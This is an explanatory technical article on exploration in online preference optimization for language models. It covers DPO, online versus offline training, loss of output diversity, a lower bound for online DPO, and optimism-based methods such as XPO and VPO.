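# Exploration strategies in online preference optimization for language models

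## How does a language model learn from preferences it gathers as it trains?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. In online preference optimization, the judgements are of the model's own responses and are collected during training, so the trainer can choose which responses to have judged, which isn't possible with a fixed set of judgements. This choice matters because judgements cost money, and the model learns very little from a comparison between two nearly identical responses. Since 2024, researchers have proposed ways to make the model explore, which here means collecting judgements on responses whose quality is still uncertain. Others have since proved that, under some conditions, the model's ordinary randomness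 provides enough exploration.

### One prompt, one round

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a round of training with a prompt that asks for places to visit in Paris. The current model produces two responses, one recommending Notre-Dame and the other suggesting the countryside instead of Paris. If a rater prefers the Notre-Dame response, an update to the model's parameters raises that response's probability relative to the other one. The updated model then produces the next pair. The rater can be a person, a reward model (a network trained on earlier judgements to score responses), or a larger language model, which Guo and colleagues used because collecting human labels during training would cost too much.

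The theory treats the language model as a policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Behind the rater's choices it assumes a reward r(x, y), a number for how good the response is, which nobody observes directly. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

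When two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time, so a single label is fairly weak evidence of which response has the higher reward unless the gap is large.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is more convenient than true. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that it requires preferences to be transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). Human choices sometimes violate this, especially when the labels combine many people's preferences. They also note that reward models based on the assumption reach only about 70% accuracy in practice. Noisy raters would limit accuracy even if the assumption held exactly, so it is hard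 to say how much of the shortfall comes from Bradley-Terry. Most theoretical work on exploration in RLHF still relies on the assumption.

### From reward to policy and back

A policy that chased estimated reward alone would drift toward whatever responses the estimate happens to overrate. RLHF therefore charges for distance from a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts:

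$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The weight β sets the price of moving away. (Some papers, Ye and colleagues' among them, write η for 1/β.)

This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on it. The derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each prompt, of

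$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big].$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In these terms the quantity to minimise is KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions match and positive otherwise. So π\* is the optimum: the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β.

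A simple example shows the effect of β. Suppose the reference policy produces response A, which has a reward of 0, 90% of the time and response B, which has a reward of 1, 10% of the time. At β = 1, the best policy produces B only about 23% of the time. At β = 0.1, it produces B more than 99.9% of the time. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference, and most of the difficulty with exploration arises when β is small.

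For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Every policy thus carries an implied reward. It is high for responses that the policy produces more often than the reference does. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that training can minimise directly over the policy π_θ, where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected:

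$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of this update is proportional to the probability, under the model's implied reward, that the rejected response is the better one. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely changes the policy.

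The loss depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt has no effect. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula and in the optimal policy, where the same factor appears in the numerator and in Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and show that, among all rewards that differ only by such per-prompt constants, exactly one has the form β log π/π_ref. This is harmless in ordinary training, but it means we can't tell from comparisons whether both Paris answers are excellent or both are dreadful. It also matters for methods that work by inflating reward estimates, because inflating the reward of every response to a prompt equally fits the labels just as well and doesn't change the best policy.

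### Offline, iterative and online training

DPO began as an offline method, in which all the preference pairs exist before training starts. In iterative training, the current policy answers a large batch of prompts, raters label the pairs, the trainer updates the policy, and the cycle repeats a few times. Ye and colleagues study the iterative version because updating a large model is expensive. Fully online training draws new pairs from the policy after every update.

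Offline and online training are points on a scale. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the scale with a single number s, the count of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. It ranges from s = 1 for fully online training to s = ∞ for offline training.

The name "online DPO" is used for two different algorithms, and the difference matters when reading proofs. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which each new policy is the best fit to all the pairs so far. Guo and colleagues instead take one gradient step on the newest pair, then move on to the next.

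Evidence from 2024 favoured fresh data, gathered during training. On a summarisation task, human raters preferred the output of Guo and colleagues' online DPO to that of offline DPO 63.74% of the time, preferred offline DPO 7.69% of the time, and judged the rest to be ties. But the training labels came from a large language model for online DPO and from stored human judgements for offline DPO, so the two methods differed in the source of their labels as well as in the freshness of their data.

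Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed much of that confusion. Their online labels came from a preference model trained on the same dataset that the offline method used, so the online runs had no additional human information. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, using a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss. Online training still did better on all four datasets. Oddly, the offline policies were better at identifying the preferred response in a pair but worse at writing good responses. Wider coverage of possible responses, the natural explanation, did not convincingly account for the gap. Offline training did improve when the fixed data came from a policy close to the starting one.

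Later studies mostly agree that online training works better than offline training, but disagree about how much. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a fixed reward model and scored it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. The starting model won 27.3% of comparisons, offline DPO won 53.2%, and online DPO won 83.1%. Refreshing the generator only every ten updates gave 81.6%, which is within noise of the fully online result. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, refreshing it every hundred updates was enough.

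The gap was far smaller in a recent production model. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared four recipes on an intermediate version of their 8-billion-parameter model. For the offline pairs, they took responses from 24 other models and used a judge's scores to pick the best and worst response to each prompt.

| Training recipe | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
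| Before preference training | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Offline and online pairs mixed | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Online DPO performed as well as the mixture on the final versions of the model, and the released 8B model was trained with online DPO alone. The 70B model needed an offline stage first, because online DPO alone left its answers short and brittle. In a test of the 8B settings on the previous generation's 70B model, Apertus 1.0, the average response shrank from 280 tokens to 160.

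In at least one study, offline training outperformed online training. *CroCo* (2026), which examines preference tuning across languages, reports that offline DPO gained roughly 0.6 over the baseline score and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps finding and exploiting the biases of an external reward model. That can happen, but it can't be the full explanation, because the Llama and Apertus runs also used external scorers and did better with online data. The quality of the scorer probably matters more than whether it is external.

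### Exploring and exploiting

Fresh data is not necessarily informative. The standard illustration is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. Machine A has paid out on 60 of 100 plays, and machine B has lost its only play. A player who exploits always chooses the machine with the better average, and so will never play B again, because A's average can no longer fall to zero. If B actually pays 80% of the time and A pays 60%, the player loses an average of a fifth of a payout on every remaining play because of one unlucky pull. Exploring means playing B partly to learn how often it pays.

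Optimism is one classic remedy. The player assumes each machine has the highest payout rate consistent with its record. After a hundred plays, A's rate is known to be near 60%. After one loss, B's rate could still plausibly be 90%, so the player chooses B. Xie and colleagues explain that either the optimistic estimate is correct and the player collects, or it is wrong and the result improves the next estimate. A bad machine therefore can't look attractive for long. In RLHF, optimism means acting on the most favourable reward function that still fits the labels.

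Thompson sampling uses a random plausible case instead of the best one. The player draws a payout rate for each machine from those still plausible, with likelier rates drawn more often, and pulls the machine with the higher rate. If every rate was equally likely at the start, the player would still choose B about one time in six after its single loss, and more often if it started to pay out. For a language model, the algorithm would randomly draw a whole reward function from those the labels have not yet ruled out, and the policy would act for one round as though that function were correct.

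Neither rule directly measures how much a play would reveal. Suppose a third lever never pays but lights a lamp over the better machine. An optimist and a Thompson sampler both ignore it, because its payout is zero in every plausible world. An information-directed player weighs the payout it would give up by pulling a lever against what the pull would reveal, so it may well try this one once. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to RLHF. Their algorithm updates its reward estimate together with a model of its uncertainty about the reward, and uses that uncertainty to choose which responses to send to the rater.

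The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A gambler can try every machine, but Apertus's text vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows more than 10^500 different responses of a hundred tokens. A label on one response is therefore useful only if it also gives information about others. The rater also doesn't score responses, but only reports which of two is better. Exploring then means choosing pairs, and deciding which response to compare with an uncertain one is a separate problem.

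### Regret, sample complexity and coverage

Theorists keep score in a few standard ways. Write J(π) for the value of the KL-regularised objective under policy π. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

The gambler stuck on machine A loses 0.2 payouts per play, so the regret reaches 200 payouts after a thousand plays and keeps growing at the same rate. An effective learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

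Sample complexity is the number of labelled comparisons the learner needs before it can output a policy within ε of the best, meaning J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε. A low average regret implies that at least one policy along the way was good, and many proofs use this fact to derive sample complexity bounds from regret bounds. Sample complexity suits a company that pays raters to judge drafts no customer will see, since the company cares mainly about the final policy. Regret is the better measure for a service that learns from live users, because poor responses during training reach those users.

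How many labels a method needs depends heavily on coverage: how much probability the distribution that supplies the responses gives to those a good policy would produce. A simple measure is the largest ratio

$$\max_{y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)},$$

where μ is the supplying distribution. A ratio of 1,000 for some response means that μ produces it a thousandth as often as the best policy would, and a learner sampling from μ has to wait correspondingly long to see it. When μ is the reference policy, the closed-form optimum shows how bad this can get. If rewards span a range of 1, the ratio can be as high as e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

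Ye and colleagues argue that fixed datasets fare badly by this standard. They used Gemma 7B as the source of the data and Gemma 2B as the model to train, and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between them, even though the two models belong to the same family. Small differences at each token multiply over a long response, so the probability ratios become very large. They conclude that a learner is unlikely to find the best policy from data collected in advance. Such data can still improve a model without leading it to the best policy. Apertus's offline pairs came entirely from other models and raised the 8B model's development average by 2.6 points.

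Xie and colleagues distinguish the coverage of a particular starting model from coverability, the coverage that the best possible sampling distribution would achieve against every policy the learner might consider. Coverability is a property of the problem and the set of candidate policies, so it can be good even when the reference policy's own coverage is very poor. In that case, a learner could gain a great deal by collecting the right data. Online training helps because each improved policy samples from a better distribution than the last. But a policy that samples only from itself, which Xie and colleagues call passive exploration, gathers labels only on responses it is already likely to produce. If it gives a good response almost no probability, that response may never come up for comparison.

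## Why can a model that samples from itself stop learning?

Passive exploration can fail in two ways. The policy's responses may become so similar that it hardly matters which one the rater prefers. Many studies have measured this loss of diversity. A good response may also be so rare that the rater never sees it. The argument for this second problem rests mainly on a lower bound that Xie and colleagues proved for online DPO.

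### How much one label is worth

Statisticians measure the value of an observation by its Fisher information, which is roughly how strongly the observation's probability depends on the unknown quantity. Fisher information has a simple form when the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the response (its features) and θ is the list of weights the learner has to estimate. The last layer of a neural reward model usually computes a weighted sum of this kind, so the same form can be used there. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies it to that layer to choose which pairs to label.

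Write Δ for the difference between the two responses' features and p = σ(θ·Δ) for the chance that the first response wins. Let h be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to θ works out to (h − p)Δ. The Fisher information is the average of this derivative multiplied by its own transpose. Since the average of (h − p)² is p(1 − p),

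$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The information from separate labels adds up. With enough labels, the inverse of the total information approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

Either factor can make a label uninformative. If the two responses have the same features, Δ is zero. If one response is almost sure to win, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and the rater's choice is predictable. Shen and colleagues compare this second case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

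The two factors pull against each other, because the reward gap is itself θ·Δ. The simplest case has a single feature with a weight of 1, so that the feature difference and the reward gap are the same number:

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information, p(1 − p) × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
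| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

In this case the most informative gap is about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. With many features, two responses can be equally good but very different, and a label on such a pair is very informative. A comparison provides little information when the two responses are similar.

The matrix ΔΔᵀ also has rank one, so a label gives information about only one combination of the weights. If a policy's responses differ mainly in length, each new label mostly gives more information about the value of length. The variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the hundredth label on the same difference reduces it by only 1%.

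All of this assumes an attentive rater. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models inattention as a factor that multiplies the reward gap between two responses before the rater chooses. It shows that when the responses are close in quality, the information each label gives about the gap is proportional to the square of that factor. On a close pair, a rater at half attention provides a quarter of the information, so the trainer needs four times as many labels to get the same information.

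DPO has no separate reward model, but its gradient has the same structure. For one pair, where r̂ is the implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big),$$

with θ now standing for the model's parameters. If the two responses are identical, the last bracket is exactly zero, whichever one the rater chose. The term 1 − σ(r̂) handles the lopsided pairs: if the implied rewards are correct, its average square is p(1 − p).

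The gradient can also fade when the two responses are similar but not identical. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the size of the last bracket by a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The update therefore goes to zero as the representations converge, provided the constant, which depends on the pair, stays bounded. The theorem is essentially a continuity result, because similar responses push the parameters in similar directions and DPO subtracts one push from the other.

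### How far training narrows the responses

Preference training reduces the variety of a model's responses. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made responses less diverse, both for a single prompt and across prompts. More recent work looks at where in training the variety disappears.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, through each training stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the responses' embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together). In the Instruct version, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed another 23%, which was more than a third of what remained, and a final stage of reinforcement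 learning removed 5%. In the Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, DPO removed only 4%, but fine-tuning had already removed 62%. The amount of diversity DPO removes evidently depends on how much is left when it begins.

Another of their measures estimates how many effectively different responses the 16 samples contain. It fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it fell to 1.3, which means that two samples are usually close to the same response. The models still varied their wording, on some tasks more than before, so counting distinct phrases can miss the change entirely.

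That complicates the use of entropy, the unpredictability of the model's next token, as a warning sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between entropy and the variety of word sequences in a model's responses. The result comes from training on checkable rewards. If it also holds for training on preferences, entropy may track wording better than meaning.

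Larger models don't seem to avoid losing variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time" and a judge model labelled features such as the location and the main character's name. Instruction-tuned models wrote much less varied stories than base models, and in most cases the larger tuned models were less varied than the smaller ones.

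Some of the lost variety is harmless, because wrong answers vary widely and a model that makes fewer mistakes therefore looks less diverse. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct responses only. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable format requirements, 83% of the narrowing remained. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% remained. In creative writing, the judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while the number of effectively different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. This change helps a user who wants one good story, but not a trainer who needs two different stories to compare.

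Olmo's DPO stage ran once on a fixed set of pairs, so evidence about models that repeatedly sample from themselves comes from smaller experiments. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) trained Mistral-7B for six rounds of iterative DPO on mathematics problems, pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones. Word sequences and meanings both became less varied from round to round. Drawing more samples made this worse. On GSM8K, the score for distinct word sequences among correct solutions was 0.345 in the best round with 10 samples per problem and 0.309 in the best round with 50.

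The experiment also shows pairs running out. Qin and colleagues needed both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem to build a pair, so they skipped every problem on which the samples were all right or all wrong. As the model improved, it produced fewer incorrect solutions to pair with the correct ones.

Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K over the six rounds, but the chance of at least one correct solution in 50 attempts barely moved. Training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) had found the same pattern. It took the problems that Mistral-7B solved only after further rounds of training and gave the model from before those rounds up to 64 attempts at each. The earlier model solved nearly all of them.

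Wu and colleagues found that gains generally levelled off or reversed slightly after four or five rounds, while the variety of wording, meaning and equations kept falling. The same happened when they replaced DPO with repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and semantic diversity fell slightly further. Repeated training on a model's own filtered output therefore makes its answers less diverse, whether or not the training uses preferences.

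The clearest comparison between offline and online training is in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, where Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 10,000 random personas, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The reward was 1 if the output had the correct format and 0 if it didn't, so it favoured no name over any other. They then counted the unique names, cities and occupations as a share of the correctly formatted outputs:

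| Model | Unique attributes | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the others because the starting model produced fewer than half as many valid outputs, and the share of unique names naturally falls as a list gets longer. The offline and online models produced almost the same number of valid outputs, so list length doesn't explain the difference between them. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute that difference to a feedback loop in which an online model generates its own training data, so the data become less varied when its responses do.

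This result doesn't follow from the KL-regularised objective. The objective's optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), which is the same for every persona with the same reward, so common and rare names would keep their relative frequencies. A small β should concentrate the policy on better responses, but here online training concentrated it on responses that were no better than the ones it dropped.

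Wang and colleagues measured the effect on preference pairs in self-rewarding training, in which a model scores its own responses and then learns from its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Over four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, and the model's representations of them became more alike. Narrowing could explain this, but the model may also have become a worse judge, since less accurate scoring would make the selection of chosen and rejected responses closer to random and also shrink the gap.

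### What happens with human raters

Large-scale human labelling shows a similar drift. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of language models, covers more than a million human preference comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Over the batches, the share of pairs that raters marked as negligibly different or unsure rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell, even though the annotators moved to harder prompts as the model improved. Meta attributes this to better models giving raters two equally good responses to choose between.

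An "unsure" rating is useful to a reward model if the two responses took different approaches, because a near-tie is then evidence that the approaches are about equally good. If the responses were near-copies, the label adds no information, and the ratings can't distinguish the two cases. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that the Llama 3 team removed pairs with similar responses before training its reward model, apparently out of concern about near-copies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team also made its prompts more complex after each round to target the model's weaknesses.

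Fresh labels can stay informative for a long time. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model whose developers retrained its reward model on each new batch of preferences. Reward models trained on earlier batches predicted only about 55–60% of the preferences in later batches of ordinary chat data, where guessing would get 50%. If the new labels had repeated the old ones, the earlier models should have done much better. Noisy labels would also lower the score, but they can't explain why accuracy on all the data combined rose from 65% to 75% over about three months of batches. A policy that answers the same few thousand problems in every round is much more likely to run out of useful comparisons.

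### A good response that never comes up

Even a policy that loses no variety can fail to learn if the best response was too rare to begin with. In the earlier example, response A has a reward of 0 and response B has a reward of 1. Suppose the reference policy produces B only once in a thousand samples. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies B's weight by e^10, about 22,000, and so produces B about 96% of the time.

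A learner that samples from the reference policy will almost always draw A twice. The two responses then have identical features, so the DPO gradient is exactly zero. Only a pair with two different responses is useful, and the chance of drawing one is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 1 in 500. The learner therefore needs about 500 pairs on average to get its first useful label, and it has a 5% chance of needing more than 1,500.

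The table adds two cases in which B is a thousand times rarer. The last column gives the shortfall from never finding B, measured as the optimal policy's KL-regularised objective minus the reference policy's.

| Reference probability of B | β | Optimal probability of B | Average pairs until the first useful one | Cost of missing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 96% | 500 | 0.31 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 2% | 500,000 | 0.002 |
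| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 99.8% | 500,000 | 0.31 |

The wait for B depends only on how rare B is, but β determines whether the wait matters. A large β penalizes leaving the reference policy so heavily that even the optimal policy rarely produces B, so a learner that misses B loses almost nothing. With a small β, the optimal policy nearly always produces B, but the learner cannot discover this from the pairs it sees.

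The first useful label may also be wrong. If B's reward is 1 higher than A's, the rater still prefers A 27% of the time. After one such label, a learner that fitted the DPO loss exactly, with no constraints on its policy, would push B's probability to zero and never sample it again. Real training takes small steps, so a single bad label does less harm.

Xie and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For any β below (log 2)/8, about 0.087, they construct a problem with two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 short of the optimum for

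$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, with one pair per round. That is about 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

The proof uses two responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. The reference policy produces the better one with probability ε = e^(−1/(8β)), and the learner can choose only between the reference policy and the optimal policy.

1. The learner starts from the reference policy. In any round, the chance of drawing the worse response twice is (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε.
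2. For such a pair, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, and the loss is log 2 under either policy. The data give no reason to prefer one policy to the other, and Xie and colleagues let the learner keep the reference policy.
3. The same thing can therefore happen in every round. Over 1/(2ε) rounds, which is the T above, the chance that the better response never appears is at least 1/4.
4. A policy that always gave the better response would earn 1 and pay a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8. The reference policy earns (1 + ε)/2 and pays nothing. Since ε is below 1/2, the difference is at least 1/8.

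The same argument covers iterative and offline DPO, so fresh data alone can't fix the problem. Xie and colleagues add that the KL penalty doesn't lead to exploration by itself when β is small. They use the result to motivate an exploration bonus, but other theorists have since proved that ordinary sampling is enough under different conditions.

### How much the bound applies to real models

This is a worst case, built to make online DPO fail. Much of the exponential growth comes from choosing a reference policy in which ε shrinks as β does, whereas lowering β for a given model doesn't make its good responses rarer. The result also depends on how the learner breaks ties. If it chose randomly between the two policies instead of keeping the reference, it would pick the optimal one half the time after the first round.

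Xie and colleagues extend the result to larger problems. Their second version starts from any reference policy over K responses, where K can be as large as e^(1/(8β)), and gives a reward of 1 to the response that the reference produces least often and 0 to all the others. The learner again has only two candidate policies and settles ties in favour of the reference. Online DPO can then fail for K/2 rounds. The learner does compare different responses here, but a comparison is useful only if the candidates imply different preferences, and both imply that any two of the common responses are equally good.

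The threshold of 0.087 depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all the rewards and β by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the gap between the two responses were 5 instead of 1/2, the same construction would work for any β up to 0.87. Using a β above 0.087, as many experiments do (Qin and colleagues used 0.4), therefore does not by itself rule out this failure.

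The biggest difference between the theorem's setting and real training is that a language model's responses share parameters, so labels on common responses also change the probability of rare ones. The theorem doesn't cover this effect. If raters consistently prefer answers that check their own arithmetic, a careful proof may become more likely before the model has ever written one. Rare responses can also become less likely, and the persona experiment suggests that they often do, since names disappeared there without any label against them.

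Real models also train on many prompts at once. Five hundred pairs would be a lot for a single question, but a training run gets through that many quickly if "response B" stands for a general approach that works on thousands of questions. But an approach that appears once in a million responses would have appeared only about twice in the million-odd comparisons Meta used for Llama 2.

Narrowing makes a rare response even harder to find. Suppose each round of training halves the probability of a response that starts at 1 in 1,000, and the learner labels 1,000 pairs per round. It can expect about two useful pairs in the first round, one in the second and half of one in the third. The expected total never exceeds about four, however many rounds follow. If the probability stayed at 1 in 1,000, the learner could expect about two useful pairs in every round.

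## How does an optimism bonus in the training loss make a model explore?

In one week of May 2024, three groups independently published nearly the same method for making DPO explore. Xie and colleagues introduced XPO (exploratory preference optimization), *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM. All three add one term to the DPO loss. The term lowers the probability of familiar responses, usually the reference policy's, until the labels show that those responses are better.

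### Building optimism into the fit

Copying the optimistic gambler would take a trustworthy margin of error on the reward of every possible response, and nobody knows how to get one from a large neural network. The three methods avoid the calculation by changing how they fit the reward. They look for a reward function that explains the labels and also promises a high value to whichever policy would be best under it:

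$$\min_r\;\big[L(r) - \alpha V(r)\big],\qquad V(r)=\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

L(r) measures how badly r predicts the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, V(r) is the value the best policy would achieve if r were true, and α sets the strength of the optimism. Mei and colleagues trace the idea to 1982 work on control problems.

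Inflating the reward for responses that raters have compared many times raises L(r), because the inflated reward predicts their choices badly. The bonus therefore tends to push the estimate too high mainly for responses that nobody has compared, where L(r) does not rise. The next policy produces some of those responses, and the new labels either confirm the high estimate or bring it down.

As written, the problem has two levels, because every candidate reward needs its own search for the best policy. The closed-form optimum from DPO removes the inner search. If π_r is the best policy for r, then for every response y

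$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\beta\log Z(x).$$

Averaged over π_r's own responses, the left side is exactly the value of π_r on that prompt. But the left side is the same number for every response, so an average over any other distribution gives the same value. Let π_cal be some fixed distribution of responses, which Mei and colleagues call the calibration distribution. Then

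$$V(r)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big],$$

with both averages also running over prompts.

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt raises V(r) but changes neither L(r) nor the best policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that an uncalibrated bonus leaves the trained policy unchanged. VPO therefore allows only rewards that average zero over the calibration distribution. V(r) can then rise only if some responses get higher rewards than the average calibration response.

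With the first average gone, and the constant log π_ref dropped, the whole problem becomes a loss on the policy:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

Here the DPO loss is a sum over all pairs collected so far. Neither a separate reward model nor an inner search is left.

### XPO, one round at a time

XPO starts from the reference policy and repeats four steps for T rounds:

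1. It takes a prompt and draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy.
2. A rater chooses the better of the two.
3. The labelled pair joins all the earlier pairs.
4. The next policy is whichever member of the policy class Π (the set of policies that training can reach) minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi).$$

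At the end, the procedure uses validation data to choose which policy to keep. With α = 0, it matches online DPO, except that online DPO draws both responses from the current policy.

It isn't obvious that lowering the probability of reference responses has anything to do with optimism. The identity above explains it. For a policy that is optimal under some reward r, the value at a prompt is

$$V = r(x,\tilde y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y|x)}.$$

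If the reward of the reference response ỹ is fixed, V must be higher when π gives ỹ less probability. Probability taken from reference responses has to go to other responses, and the shift is worth the KL penalty only if those others have higher rewards. A policy that gives reference responses very little probability therefore implies that much better responses exist.

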